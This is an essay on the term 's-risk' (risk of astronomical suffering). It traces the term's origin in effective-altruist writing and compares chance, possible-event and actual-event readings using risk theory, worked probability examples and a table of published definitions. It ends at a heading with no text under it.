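# What "s-risk" refers to: the risk of vast suffering or the suffering itself, and how the term is defined

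## Where the term "s-risk" comes from and why its reference is unclear

"S-risk" is short for "suffering risk". Researchers who study the long-term future use the term, loosely, for a risk of suffering on a vast scale. It came into use around 2016 and follows the pattern of "x-risk", short for "existential risk", which covers human extinction and comparably permanent losses. Much of the writing on s-risks comes from effective altruism, a movement of people trying to work out how to do the most good with limited money and time.

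The term "s-risk" seems to stand for two different things, and possibly three: the chance that vast suffering comes about, an event that would bring it about, or such an event once it has happened. People in the field would find nothing odd in either "An agreement on how to settle other planets could reduce s-risks" or "If an s-risk occurs, it may last for millions of years." The natural reading of the first sentence is that the agreement would make vast suffering less likely, which treats an s-risk as a chance. In the second, an s-risk is something that occurs, which a chance can't do. The difference matters to anyone who hears that there is an s-risk on a distant planet and wants to know whether creatures there are suffering or only might be.

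### From existential risk to s-risk

The term "s-risk" is modelled on the work of the philosopher Nick Bostrom. In *Existential Risks*, Bostrom (2002) sorted risks by how many people they threaten and how badly, and reserved the word "existential" for the worst category. He defined an existential risk as "One where an adverse outcome would either annihilate Earth-originating intelligent life or ...". "One" here means "a risk", so Bostrom is defining which risks are existential and assumes the reader knows what a risk is. He distinguishes the risk from the adverse outcome, and shortly afterwards calls such outcomes "existential disasters".

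Bostrom does not use "risk" in the same sense throughout his paper. He calls the first test of an atomic bomb the first man-made existential risk, because there was some concern at the time that the explosion might ignite the atmosphere. This was physically impossible, but in his view a risk requires only some subjective probability of a bad outcome, given what people know at the time. Here the risk is an event that took place without causing a disaster. Later he describes erroneous collective suicide as an existential risk with an extremely slight probability, and there the risk is the possible disaster itself. He also writes of a small risk "that" an asteroid will wipe humanity out, where "risk" means the chance of this happening. The inconsistency does little harm in Bostrom's paper, because the context makes each meaning clear, but it matters more once other people build a new term on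 the same pattern.

People wrote about the possibility of vast future suffering before the term "s-risk" existed. In *Risks of Astronomical Future Suffering*, Tomasik (2011) asked whether the spread of Earth-based life into space would increase or decrease total suffering. He estimated a probability of about 70% that colonization by humans or their descendants would cause more suffering than it reduced. This estimate set aside happiness and any compromises that people worried about suffering might reach with supporters of colonization. Brian Tomasik, an essayist who co-founded the Foundational Research Institute (now the Center on Long-Term Risk) in 2013, revised the essay several times, most recently in July 2019. Even that version doesn't contain "s-risk" or "suffering risk". The closest phrase is the one in the title, and the body mostly refers to "scenarios".

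In mid-2016, his colleague Lukas Gloor did not yet use the short form "s-risk". In *Suffering-focused AI safety*, Gloor (2016) writes of "risks of astronomical disvalue" and "risks of astronomical suffering" when he discusses what people should try to avoid or reduce. He calls the futures themselves "outcomes" and "bad-case scenarios", so readers can usually tell whether he means the risk or the outcome.

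A few months later, David Althaus and Gloor separated suffering risks from existential risks in the Center on Long-Term Risk's *Reducing Risks of Astronomical Suffering* (2016). They objected that Bostrom's definition groups two very different kinds of event: those that lead to vast suffering, and those that lead to extinction or to a failure to reach humanity's potential. Many value systems, they argued, would not rank extinction as the worst possible outcome. They also complained that people often used "existential risk" to mean only "risk of extinction", which left the quality of the surviving future out of the discussion. They therefore proposed treating suffering risks as a category of their own.

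Althaus and Gloor make a small change when they quote Bostrom, and it matters for what the new term refers to. The current version of their essay gives his definition of existential risk as "an adverse outcome [which] would" annihilate intelligent life or curtail its potential, with an ellipsis replacing "One where" and the word "which" inserted. Bostrom's sentence defines the risk as a situation in which a bad outcome would have certain effects, whereas the shortened version defines it as the bad outcome itself. Althaus and Gloor probably didn't mean anything by the edit, which makes the sentence smoother, but it shows how easily "risk" can shift from one meaning to the other, even when people are trying to define it.

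In their first footnote, they write that Tomasik "essentially coined the term". The qualifier is needed because Tomasik supplied the idea and a long phrase for it, which was shortened to "suffering risk". (The same footnote records Bostrom's alternative, "hyper-existential catastrophe", which plainly names an event.) In "risk of suffering", the "of" makes clear that suffering is what might happen. English compounds are less informative. A flood risk is the chance of a flood, whereas a security risk may be a person who threatens security. "Suffering risk" could follow either pattern, and "s-risk" is even less clear because it leaves out the word "suffering".

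The earliest use of the short form is harder to establish. The best candidate is Althaus and Gloor's essay *Reducing risks of astronomical suffering*, which first appeared in September 2016. Its current summary introduces both "suffering risks" and "s-risks", but that is not quite proof, because the essay was last edited in August 2019 and its wording has changed. In the abstract that circulates as Althaus and Gloor (2019), space colonization may produce "astronomical quantities of suffering", where the current summary has "cosmically significant amounts". Both versions contain "s-risks", so the abbreviation remained through at least one revision.

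Gloor's report, dated June 2016, does not use the abbreviation "s-risk", although he was evidently still adding to the report in July, since it links to a blog post from 8 July. By 2017 the abbreviation was in regular use. Max Daniel of the Foundational Research Institute gave a talk titled "S-risks" in Boston that year, and *Superintelligence as a Cause or Cure for Risks of Astronomical Suffering* (Sotala and Gloor, 2017) used the term in a computing journal, with a definition that reuses Bostrom's wording, "where an adverse outcome would". September 2016 is therefore a good estimate for the first published use, though someone at the institute may well have been saying "s-risk" before then.

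### Who uses the term

The Center on Long-Term Risk has done the most to establish the term. In *S-risks*, Daniel said that reducing these risks was the institute's main focus. The center's *Beginner's guide to reducing s-risks* still describes research on them as recent and notes that they may have causes nobody has identified yet. The Center for Reducing Suffering uses "s-risks" as shorthand for risks of astronomical suffering and also uses the singular without an article, as in "reduce s-risk", much as one might speak of reducing fire risk.

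Outside these two groups, philosophers and other writers on the long-term future use the term and discuss the idea, and some of them prefer a wider set of terms. For example, *Ethical analysis of purported risks and disasters involving suffering* (Knutsson 2025) uses both "risks" and "disasters" in its title. Published definitions of "s-risk" differ on how much suffering is required and on whether the term refers to the risk or to the event.

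### Two scenarios

One concrete case is the spread of animal life to other planets. People might alter Mars or another planet so that Earth life can live there (terraforming), or send capsules of simple organisms to planets around other stars and leave them to evolve (directed panspermia). If animals eventually appeared, they would starve, fall ill and eat one another as they do on Earth, and this might happen on a great many planets. Tomasik points out that appreciably more planets may be able to support life than already have it.

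The philosopher David Pearce has imagined the opposite, "cosmic rescue missions" in which probes would relieve the suffering of wild animals on other worlds. Tomasik is unconvinced, because no one has found any such animals, alien life might consist of bacteria and plants, and environmentalists might well ask that alien habitats be left alone. He also doubts his own scenario. People might not support spreading life on this scale, and terraforming would take at least thousands of years, by which time digital minds that don't need habitable planets would probably have arrived.

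The second case involves those minds. A future civilisation, or a very capable AI system, might want to know how often intelligent life evolves, and could investigate by repeatedly simulating the evolution of life on many kinds of planet. A coarse simulation would track only populations and climates, but a fine-grained one might model individual animals in such detail that they could feel pain. Every run would then repeat the hunger and early death of the animals it copied. Tomasik imagines decillions of simulated learners with enough self-awareness to suffer (a decillion is a one followed by 33 zeros). Gloor says only that such simulations might be detailed enough to contain sentient minds. The suffering would be a by-product of curiosity or planning, and would not require anyone to be cruel.

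### Event, outcome, probability and expected value

Four ordinary notions are enough to distinguish these cases. An event is something that happens, such as the launch of the capsules. In probability theory, the word covers anything that may or may not happen, so an event in this sense can have a probability of one in ten and never occur. An outcome is how things turn out, such as planets full of starving animals or planets on which nothing grew. Writers on the future often use "event" and "outcome" interchangeably, which is harmless for many purposes, but the launch and the starvation could be millions of years apart.

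Bostrom uses "probability" to mean the best current subjective estimate of how likely something is. Before the first atomic bomb test in 1945, given the evidence people had, there was some chance that the bomb would ignite the atmosphere and destroy the world, although this was physically impossible. If risk depends on subjective probability, there was a risk at the time, and better calculations removed it without any change in the atmosphere.

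In their Center on Long-Term Risk essay, Althaus and Gloor stress that vast suffering could come about in many different ways, so the probability of at least one may be fairly high even if each is unlikely. For example, if ten independent scenarios each have a probability of 3%, the chance that at least one occurs is about 26% (1 − 0.97¹⁰). The figure would be 30% if the scenarios excluded one another, and 3% if they all occurred or all failed to occur together. People tend to misjudge such combined probabilities. Althaus and Gloor cite experiments by the psychologists Maya Bar-Hillel and Efrat Neter in which most people judged an "either this or that" to be less likely than one of its parts, which is impossible. The ten scenarios in the example count as ten s-risks if the term refers to scenarios, but as one s-risk of 26% if it refers to the overall chance.

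Expected value brings probability and size together. To find it, multiply the value of each possible outcome by its probability and add up the results. Tomasik works through a case in which he measures suffering in negative units. Colonization of space by a civilisation with humane values would produce −0.5 units, and colonization by anyone else, including an average alien species, would produce −1. Let Q be the probability that humane values lose control of colonization from Earth. The expected value of going ahead is then

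−1 × Q + (−0.5) × (1 − Q),

which comes to −0.75 if Q is one half. If Earth stays at home, aliens may colonize the region later with some probability P, and the expected value is −1 × P. Going ahead is the better choice only if P exceeds 0.75, and Tomasik finds it hard to be that confident that other colonizers exist. He then lets the harm done by a runaway AI vary separately, for humans and aliens alike. Even if such an AI caused no suffering at all, the threshold for P would fall only to one half.

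In this model, colonization from Earth yields either −0.5 or −1, and the expected value of −0.75 is the average of the two, so no one could ever observe that amount of suffering. The average can also be a poor guide to the typical case. Althaus and Gloor think it plausible that the future holds more happiness than suffering in expectation (if extreme happiness and extreme suffering count equally), but they add that the median future is less likely to be positive, because most of the expected happiness comes from a few improbable scenarios that contain enormous amounts of it. As an invented example, if 99 of 100 equally likely futures have a value of −1 and the other has a value of +1,000, the average is about +9, even though there is a 99% chance of a bad future.

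One can therefore lower the expected suffering from a given danger by making the event less likely or by making it less terrible if it happens. Gloor's report contains proposals of the second kind under the name "graceful fails". One is a backup goal for an AI system, simpler and less ambitious than its main goal, which would take over if the main goal turned out not to meet certain safety criteria. The backup would not change the probability that the main goal fails, but the resulting future would contain less suffering. Both kinds of work are called reducing s-risks, so even the verb in the first of the two opening sentences could mean lowering either the probability of the event or its severity.

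## What the word "risk" can refer to

The term "s-risk" is ambiguous because "risk" already has several meanings in ordinary English. In the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Risk* (2007), Sven Ove Hansson first explains that people use the word informally, and often rather vaguely, when something undesirable may happen but is not certain to. He then lists five more specific meanings that are common across disciplines.

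### Five meanings of "risk"

Statements about smoking illustrate three of these senses. If a doctor calls lung cancer one of the major risks for smokers, "risk" means an unwanted event that may or may not occur. If she calls smoking the biggest health risk in the country, it means the cause of such an event. If she tells a patient that the risk of a smoking-related disease shortening his life is about 50%, it means a probability. She could use all three senses in one conversation without confusing him, even though they refer to things as different as a disease, a habit and a percentage.

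Risk analysts often use "risk" to mean an expected value, and for accidents they commonly measure severity by the number of deaths. If a ferry has a 1% chance each year of an accident that would kill 200 people, the risk in this sense is two deaths a year. Hansson traces this use in risk analysis to a 1975 study of nuclear reactor safety. It is now the standard technical meaning in many fields, and some analysts accept no other. The use seems to be older outside risk analysis. Knowles, in *The riskiness of Risk*, reproduces the entry from the 1961 dictionary *Webster's Third*, which already includes the product of the amount that may be lost and the probability of losing it.

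Decision theorists say a decision is made "under risk" if the probabilities are known, as in roulette, and "under uncertainty" if they are not, as in choosing a career. Hansson points out that the only clear cases of known probabilities are textbook ones with fair coins and dice. Nobody knows the probability that a future civilisation will simulate suffering animals, so there would be hardly any s-risks in this sense, and we can set this meaning aside here.

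Most people do not use the word "risk" numerically. In *Risk and Quantification*, Boholm (2019) studied over 16,000 uses of the noun in Swedish and English, in material ranging from news articles and fiction to government websites, and found that most were not quantitative. Even writers who did quantify a risk seldom gave a number, and preferred phrases like "high risk" or "increased risk". In an earlier study of everyday language, *The Concepts of Risk, Safety, and Security*, Boholm, Möller and Hansson (2016) concluded that the word has so many senses that a single definition would be extremely difficult. Someone who meets "s-risk" for the first time therefore has no particular reason to take it for a probability.

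Specialists also vary in how they use the word. *Two Types of AI Existential Risk* (Kasirzadeh, 2024) covers four of Hansson's meanings (all but the one about decisions) and observes that existential risk researchers use both the numerical and the non-numerical ones. In one example, a medical chatbot has a 1% chance of giving incorrect advice, and a liability claim costs $500,000 on average. The risk, as an expected value, is $5,000 per consultation.

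Real sentences can be hard to sort by sense. Kasirzadeh illustrates risk as an unwanted event with a sentence in which power-seeking AI systems "pose a major existential risk to humanity". Linguists at the University of Colorado grouped uses of the noun "risk" by sense and put a very similar sentence, about a medication that may pose risks for pregnant women, under "threat". That sense is closer to the cause of the harm than to the harm itself.

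### Attempts at a single definition

The International Organization for Standardization (ISO) defines risk as "effect of uncertainty on objectives" in its 2018 guidelines on risk management, which the European Union Agency for Railways' *Risk* page reproduces. An effect is a deviation from the expected, for better or worse. A company that plans to open a factory in May therefore faces a risk because the factory might open late, in July, or early, in March. According to a note in the guidelines, people usually express a risk in terms of its sources, the potential events, their consequences and their likelihood.

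The ISO definition does not carry over well to s-risks. If people expected a future full of suffering and got a happy one, that would be a deviation from the expected, but nobody would call it an s-risk. The European Union Agency for Railways reproduces a 2015 version of the definition with a note that people sometimes use "risk" only where the possible consequences are negative. The definition also leaves it unclear when a risk exists. Strictly, there is no deviation until something has departed from the plan, yet a note to the definition mentions potential events, and managers list risks long before anything goes wrong.

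OPSS, Britain's product safety regulator, published a lexicon in 2021 to help its staff and others communicate clearly about risk. It consulted a panel of its own experts and then a panel of outside academics to reach a consensus on the wording. The main entry defines risk as a quantity, a function of the level of a hazard and the likelihood that the hazard will cause harm. But the note underneath says "Risk is an event that can have negative impact (harm)." Elsewhere in the lexicon, a hazardous event "would cause the risk", and mitigation limits the harm that occurs "when a risk is realised". If two expert panels accepted these different uses in a document meant to make communication clearer, it is not surprising that writers less focused on terminology use "s-risk" in more than one way.

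Many organisations keep registers of risks, but the entries are hard to count or compare unless we know what kind of thing they describe. Donato and Barton (2025), in *An ontological analysis of risk in Basic Formal Ontology*, argue that a risk is a role. Basic Formal Ontology is a scheme of very general categories, such as objects, processes and properties, that people use to make databases compatible. In this scheme, a role is a property that a thing has because of its circumstances. An orange that wins a fruit competition has the role of winner, and it would lose that role without any physical change if the judges took the prize away.

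In the paper's main example, a man called Paul walks under an unstable ceiling. The instability is part of the ceiling's physical make-up, whether or not anyone is below. Barton and a co-author had earlier identified the risk with this instability, which would count as a risk as long as someone found its possible results undesirable. Donato and Barton now argue that the ceiling also has a separate property, the risk role, because Paul is under it and does not want to be hurt. An enemy who wanted Paul crushed would see the same ceiling as an opportunity. When Paul leaves the room, the instability remains but the risk disappears. If the ceiling falls on him, the collapse realises the instability and the injury realises the risk.

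This account is useful for "s-risk" because it allows a role to exist without ever being realised. Paul was at risk even if the ceiling never falls. This is surprisingly awkward to express in Basic Formal Ontology, which only allows classes that have a member at some time in the history of the world. If the ceiling never collapses, the class of its collapses is empty. Donato and Barton avoid this problem by starting from collapses in general, which do have members, and adding that any collapse that realised this instability would have to involve this ceiling.

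Vast future suffering is harder to describe this way, even though suffering in general exists. Paul and the ceiling exist, but the animals that might starve on other planets do not, and neither do the capsules of organisms that might take life there. Donato and Barton offer their account only as a sufficient condition for being a risk, and leave open whether something that isn't a material object could bear a risk.

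They also hold that Paul's knowledge is irrelevant, so he is at risk even if he is asleep or has no idea that the ceiling is unstable. Bostrom took the opposite view of the 1945 bomb test, treating the risk as dependent on what people knew at the time. Everyday usage seems to fit the view that knowledge is irrelevant. In the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Hansson gives the example of someone who doesn't know whether a grass snake is poisonous. She is uncertain, but there is no risk of being poisoned, because the snake has no poison.

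### Chance, possible event and actual event

The three readings of "s-risk" mentioned at the outset are enough to discuss the term. We can call them the chance sense (the probability of vast suffering), the possible-event sense (an event or scenario that would cause it) and the actual-event sense (such an event once it has happened).

"Risk" in the sense of a chance is what Hansson calls probability. In the sense of a possible event, it covers what he calls an unwanted event and much of what he calls a cause. For example, the starvation of the animals and the launch of the capsules that led to it could each count as an event that would bring about suffering. Some causes, such as indifference to animals, are not events. Someone who calls this indifference an s-risk presumably means that it makes certain events more likely, and could easily say that instead. Expected value depends on both the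 chance and the severity of an event, and "expected suffering" is a clearer name for it than "s-risk".

Hansson's list does not include the actual-event sense. Even when "risk" on that list means an unwanted event, the event is one that may or may not occur. The dictionary entry that Knowles reproduces also lacks this sense. It covers possibilities of loss, dangerous things and people, and several insurance terms, but no loss that has already taken place. English speakers do not normally call a flood a "flood risk" once it has started. Using "s-risk" for suffering that is already happening therefore stretches the word "risk", although it is an easy step from "an s-risk may occur" to "an s-risk has occurred".

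The possible-event sense lies between the other two. The phrase "events that would bring about vast suffering" describes events, but "would" leaves open whether any of them will ever happen. Suppose a town's engineers list three floods that would destroy it, and none occurs in the next century. The listed floods resemble real ones in that they have causes and victims, and one can ask how deep the water would be. But they also resemble a chance of flooding, because they can be on the list even if the town never floods. They need not even be compatible with one another, since a flood that destroyed the whole town in spring would rule out another destroying it that autumn.

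Almost any disaster that one can describe without contradiction is possible in some sense, and a list of them all would never end. In practice, people leave out scenarios they consider too unlikely, so they need some idea of how likely an event is before they can decide whether to list it.

The philosopher Duncan Pritchard has proposed judging risk by possible worlds instead of probability. On his account, an event is risky if it happens in a close possible world, which roughly means that the world would not have to be very different for the event to happen. The closer the nearest such world is, the greater the risk. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry raises the objection that it is far from clear how to define the distance between possible worlds. It is hard to see how anyone would estimate that distance for events millions of years in the future, so the chance sense is defined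 here by probability.

### Testing the senses with verbs

Replacing "risk" with another word can show which sense someone has in mind. The University of Colorado linguists use this test. If "probability" or "chance" fits, the risk is a quantity, and if "menace" or "threat" fits, it is a source of harm. With "s-risk", the verb often shows which sense is meant.

| Verb | Chance | Possible event | Actual event |
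|---|---|---|---|
| reduce | natural | only in the sense of making it milder, or making such events fewer | only in the sense of relieving it |
| face | natural | natural | natural while it lasts |
| cause | strained | natural with "could" | natural in the past tense |
| occur | impossible | natural with "may" | natural in the past tense |
| materialise | acceptable | natural | natural in the past tense |

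The verb "reduce" suggests that "risk" means chance. One of the Colorado examples is the advice to clean a wound every day to reduce the risk of infection, where "chance" could replace "risk". The plural is less clear, because "reduce s-risks" could also mean making them fewer, as in "reduce errors". The verb "face" does little to distinguish the senses, because a town can face a 2% chance of a flood, a possible flood that its engineers have described, or a flood that is already under way.

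"Cause" suggests that the risk is an event, since we usually speak of causing things like floods and wars rather than probabilities. This isn't conclusive, because in another of the Colorado examples dry underbrush is "creating a serious fire risk" before there is any fire, and OPSS refers to a hazardous event that would cause a risk. "An arms race could cause s-risks" might therefore mean that it could lead to vast suffering or only that it could make vast suffering possible.

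The verb "occur" is the best test of whether "risk" refers to an event, because a probability of 2% can't occur. Someone who writes that an s-risk may occur has an event in mind, and the tense shows whether it is still only possible. "Materialise" is less decisive. When a fear materialises, the feared disaster has happened, but the fear is not the disaster. Similarly, someone can say that an s-risk has materialised and mean by "s-risk" only the earlier chance. Donato and Barton make this distinction in the ceiling case, where the injury to Paul realises the risk but is not the risk itself.

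*On the Awkward Polysemy of the Verb risk*, by Kjellmer, suggests why people rarely notice the difference between these senses, using evidence from the verb. "I might risk my life doing this" and "I might risk my own death doing this" describe the same danger, although the first names what the speaker could lose and the second names the harm. Kjellmer classified 665 examples of the verb from a collection of modern English texts. The object was the harm in about 59% of them and the thing or action put at risk in about 38%, and most of the rest could be read either way. Kjellmer thinks that when the difference doesn't matter, people settle for a vaguer meaning that covers both. Readers can likewise take "reduce s-risks" to mean that there will probably be less suffering, without deciding which sense is intended. This works well unless someone asks how much a policy has reduced an s-risk, or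 how many s-risks are left.

### Two policies and one scenario

Suppose only one scenario could lead to vast suffering. It has a probability of 2% and would bring 1,000 units of suffering, so the expected suffering is 0.02 × 1,000 = 20 units. One policy would halve the probability, which would reduce the expected suffering to 0.01 × 1,000 = 10 units. Another would halve the severity, which would reduce it to 0.02 × 500 = 10 units. Assume for now that 500 units still count as vast.

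| | No policy | Halve the probability | Halve the severity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chance of vast suffering | 2% | 1% | 2% |
| Suffering if the scenario happens | 1,000 | 1,000 | 500 |
| Expected suffering | 20 | 10 | 10 |
| Scenarios that could bring vast suffering | 1 | 1 | 1 |

When "s-risk" means the chance of vast suffering, halving the probability halves the s-risk, but halving the severity doesn't change it. There is a single overall chance, so it makes little sense to ask how many s-risks there are unless one divides that chance among particular scenarios.

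In the possible-event sense, there is one s-risk both before and after either policy. If "reduced" means that the event has become less severe, then only the policy that halves the severity reduces the s-risk, which is the reverse of the result in the chance sense. The policy that halves the probability makes the event less likely but no less severe. Two people who agree on every number in the table could therefore disagree about which policy reduced the s-risk.

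In the actual-event sense, there are no s-risks yet, so neither policy has reduced one. The policy that halves the probability raises the chance that there will never be an s-risk from 98% to 99%. If the scenario happens anyway, there will be one s-risk of 1,000 units, the same as if nobody had acted. Under the other policy, the s-risk would be 500 units.

The two policies are equally good only when measured by expected suffering. That is probably what most people want to know when choosing between them, but readers can't tell from the claim "both policies halved the s-risk" that the speaker means expected suffering. The comparison also depends on the assumption that 500 units counts as vast suffering. If vast suffering required at least 600 units, halving the severity would reduce the chance of vast suffering to zero. There would then be no s-risk in any of the three senses, even though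 there was still a 2% chance of 500 units of suffering.

Counting s-risks is an even less reliable guide. If a second, independent scenario would also bring 1,000 units of suffering but has a probability of only 0.1%, the overall chance of vast suffering rises to about 2.1% and the expected suffering to 21 units. A third policy that removes the new scenario entirely would lower the expected suffering to 20 units, while either of the other policies would lower it to 11. But only the third policy reduces the number of possible events, so someone who measured success by the number of s-risks would choose the policy that reduces expected suffering the least.

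The number of s-risks also depends on how finely one divides the scenarios. The scenario with a probability of 2% could also be described as twenty mutually exclusive variants, each with a probability of 0.1%, which would make twenty s-risks instead of one. Donato and Barton run into the same problem on a smaller scale. The unstable ceiling poses two risks to Paul if he cares about his clothes, which the debris could ruin, as well as his health. It also poses two risks if he cares only about his health but somebody has covered the ceiling in poisonous paint.

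### The same ambiguity in "existential risk"

The inconsistency in Bostrom's 2002 use of "risk" also appears in later work. Torres (2015), in *A New Typology of Risks*, discusses the classification that Bostrom and Milan Ćirković used in *Global Catastrophic Risks*, a book they edited in 2008. In Torres's summary, an existential risk is "any adverse outcome", such as extinction, that affects Earth-originating intelligent life and is "transgenerational in scope and terminal in intensity". A few lines later, Torres says the classification is based on an analysis of risk as the probability of an event multiplied by its consequences. A risk can't be both an outcome and this product. If a disaster has a 2% probability and would destroy 1,000 units of value, the adverse outcome is the loss of all 1,000 units, whereas the product is 20.

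Torres revises the classification, mainly by separating how far a risk's effects extend in space from how long they last, but the new version has the same ambiguity, and Torres does not comment on it. The new version is a chart on which each dot stands for a risk, and Torres suggests that darker dots could represent more probable risks. This only makes sense if the dots are possible events, because a product of probability and consequences would already include the probability. Some of the dots are possible events, such as an engineered pandemic and an all-out nuclear war. But others are Superstorm Sandy, which struck in 2012, and the volcanic winter that followed the prehistoric eruption of Toba, and there is no longer any question of how likely these are because they have already happened.

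None of this affects the chart, which sorts events by their extent and severity, because past and possible storms have both. But it does affect the count of existential risks so far. If an existential risk is an adverse outcome that has come about, there appear to have been none. If it is an occasion when people could not rule out such an outcome, there has been at least one, because Bostrom counts the bomb test of 1945.

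## How published texts define and use "s-risk"

Most published definitions of "s-risk" don't specify what "risk" means, so the term has the same ambiguity as "existential risk". In some definitions, an s-risk is the risk of a terrible event, while in others it is the event itself or a whole scenario that contains it. Althaus and Gloor have published definitions of both kinds in different versions of the same essay.

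### How Althaus and Gloor's definition changed

Althaus and Gloor's essay for the Center on Long-Term Risk, as quoted in 2017, defined s-risks as "events that would bring about suffering on an astronomical scale", vastly exceeding all suffering on Earth so far. The current version defines them as "risks of events that bring about suffering in cosmically significant amounts".

The old wording uses "s-risk" in the possible-event sense. The new wording drops "would" and uses "risks of" to show that the event is uncertain. This fits the chance sense best, because if "risk" meant an event here, s-risks would be events of events.

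Suppose there is a 2% chance that a future civilisation will run simulations containing vast suffering. Under the old definition, the s-risk is the running of the simulations, and its probability is 2%. Under the new one, the s-risk is the 2% chance itself. "The probability of the s-risk" would then strictly mean the probability that such a chance exists, which anyone who accepts the 2% figure would have to put at 100%.

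Althaus and Gloor probably didn't intend to redefine s-risks from events to risks. They also changed how much suffering an s-risk requires, and they spend several sentences explaining what they mean by "significant", but they don't explain the change from events to risks.

If the essay's header is right about the last edit, the definition changed between 2017 and August 2019. There are two weak reasons to favour the end of that period. In 2018 Gloor still used the older pattern for a related term, defining "downside risks" as "events that would bring about disvalue" on an unprecedented scale, in a passage that Knutsson quotes. The abstract with the older wording also circulates as a Center on Long-Term Risk publication from 2019, although that entry may combine an old abstract with a new date. The summer of 2019 is therefore a reasonable guess. The essay may also have first appeared with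 a different definition from the one people quoted in 2017.

Later writers have not always noticed the revision. In his 2023 beginner's guide for the Center on Long-Term Risk, Anthony DiGiovanni quotes the new wording but cites it as "Althaus and Gloor 2016". The reading list on the EA Forum, a discussion site for effective altruists, dates the same essay to August 2019. Someone who relied on DiGiovanni's citation would think that "s-risk" had meant a risk of certain events from the beginning, and might accuse anyone who called s-risks "events" in 2017 of misusing the term, when that person may have been following the definition of the time.

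The written version of Daniel's 2017 talk gives two definitions, and the first is hard to date. The opening paragraph contains the new definition almost word for word. Further down, Daniel suggests a different one: "One where an adverse outcome would bring about severe suffering on a cosmic scale". He seems to have added an opening definition after a reader complained of having to scroll a long way to find out what an s-risk was, but that paragraph may originally have contained the older wording. A note in the text mentions an update in June 2019, and the opening paragraph could have changed then. The definition further down is easier to date, because Sotala and Gloor published a nearly identical one in 2017.

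There is also a transcript of Daniel's talk, *Why S-risks are the worst existential risks, and how to prevent them*. He begins with a story from the television series *Black Mirror*, in which a man breaks the will of an uploaded human mind by making her experience months of solitary confinement in a few seconds. In the written version, he then says that many plausible scenarios are like this one or worse, and "I'll call these s-risks". In the transcript, he says that we face "risks of scenarios" like this, and "I'll call these risks S-risks". The term therefore refers to the scenarios in the written version and to the risks of them in the transcript, though he is very unlikely to have meant anything by the difference.

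### Definitions modelled on Bostrom's

Daniel's phrase "One where an adverse outcome would" comes from Bostrom's definition of existential risk. Althaus and Gloor shorten that definition, using brackets, so that the adverse outcome itself becomes the risk, and this affects the argument that follows. They object that the definition "lumps together events" of different kinds, which fits their shortened version, about outcomes, better than Bostrom's sentence, about risks. In the next paragraph they describe existential risks as risks of "mere" extinction or failed potential, which again treats extinction as the possible outcome rather than the risk.

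Two other texts from their institute, one by Daniel and one by Sotala and Gloor, quote the relevant part of Bostrom's definition accurately, even though Gloor also co-wrote the essay that changes it. Both texts then follow Bostrom's pattern in their own definitions. Sotala and Gloor define an s-risk as "One where an adverse outcome would bring about severe suffering on an astronomical scale".

Like Bostrom's definition, this one separates the risk from the adverse outcome but doesn't explain what a risk is. Reading "risk" as "chance" gives "a chance where an adverse outcome would bring about suffering", which is barely grammatical. "A situation where an adverse outcome would bring about suffering" reads much better, and suggests something like a rocket ready for launch. The s-risk would then be the source of the danger. This is close to the possible-event sense but not quite the same, since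 the event to be avoided is the adverse outcome.

Sotala and Gloor point out that if even a small fraction of a vast future population lived in hellish circumstances, this would outweigh all the suffering in Earth's history. Then, in the sentence before their definition, they "term the possibility of such outcomes a suffering risk". On their account, an s-risk is therefore the possibility of such an outcome, not the suffering itself or the event that causes it. Daniel doesn't make this distinction explicit, but when he sums up his definition he calls s-risks "risks of severe suffering", which also suggests that he means the chance of suffering.

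### Definitions as events and scenarios

Tobias Baumann's 2017 introduction for the Center for Reducing Suffering uses both kinds of definition. The summary says that the irresponsible use of new technology may lead to astronomical suffering, and that "Such risks" are called s-risks. In the main text, Baumann imagines a future development like factory farming but far larger, and writes "Such events are called s-risks", adding in brackets that the term is short for "risks of astronomical suffering". Read literally, this makes an event a risk of suffering. That could be true of an event that may or may not cause suffering, but the events he describes do cause it.

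In his 2022 book *Avoiding the Worst*, in a sentence quoted by Knutsson, Baumann describes s-risks as "scenarios that involve severe suffering on an astronomical scale", whereas he had earlier called them risks or events. A scenario is usually longer than an event. For example, it might begin with the launch of capsules carrying simple organisms and end with the starvation of animals on other planets, and it could include a good deal of happiness along the way. But "scenario" and "event" both describe something that may happen, so this definition also uses the possible-event sense.

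Knutsson uses Baumann's sentence to explain the term in his 2025 paper, and adds in a footnote that Daniel, as well as Sotala and Gloor, have similar formulations. The formulations require similar amounts of suffering, but Baumann defines s-risks as scenarios, whereas Sotala and Gloor define them as the possibility of certain outcomes. Knutsson cites work on concepts of risk elsewhere in the paper, so he is not careless about the word, and the difference evidently didn't matter for his purposes.

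The definitions that newcomers are likely to find online are closer to the chance sense. The EA Forum's reference page *S-risk* defines an s-risk as "a risk involving the creation of suffering on an astronomical scale". "Involving" is less clear than "of", because an event can also involve the creation of suffering. The corresponding page on LessWrong, a forum about rationality and AI, defines s-risks as "risks of the creation of intense suffering in the far future". Its revision history shows that contributors added "intense" to an earlier version but kept "risks of the creation of".

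The term also appears in a textbook on AI safety. In the chapter *The AI Risk Spectrum*, Grey and Segerie (2025) have a box on s-risks under the heading "Risks of extended suffering". In the text below it, they write that s-risks "represent scenarios" in which the future contains far more suffering than exists today. They also write that s-risks "create futures filled with terrible suffering", citing Althaus and Gloor, Baumann and DiGiovanni. A chance of suffering can't create a future, so the term here must refer to an event or its cause.

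| Text | Date of wording | Wording | Sense |
|---|---|---|---|
| Althaus and Gloor, older version | in use by 2017 | "events that would bring about" | possible event |
| Althaus and Gloor, current version | probably 2019 | "risks of events that bring about" | chance |
| Daniel, transcript | 2017 | "risks of severe involuntary suffering" | chance |
| Daniel, main text | 2017 | "One where an adverse outcome would" | unclear, but separate from the outcome |
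| Daniel, opening paragraph | uncertain | "risks of events that bring about" | chance |
| Sotala and Gloor | 2017 | "the possibility of such outcomes" | chance |
| Baumann, summary of introduction | 2017 | "Such risks of astronomical suffering" | chance |
| Baumann, main text of introduction | 2017 | "Such events" | possible event |
| Baumann's book, quoted by Knutsson | 2022 | "scenarios that involve severe suffering" | possible event |
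| DiGiovanni, quoting Althaus and Gloor | 2023 | "risks of events that bring about" | chance |
| EA Forum | undated | "a risk involving the creation of suffering" | chance or possible event |
| LessWrong | undated | "risks of the creation of intense suffering" | chance |
| Grey and Segerie | 2025 | "scenarios where the future contains" | possible event |

None of the definitions in the table requires that the suffering has already happened, so none of them uses the actual-event sense.

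### One case under each definition

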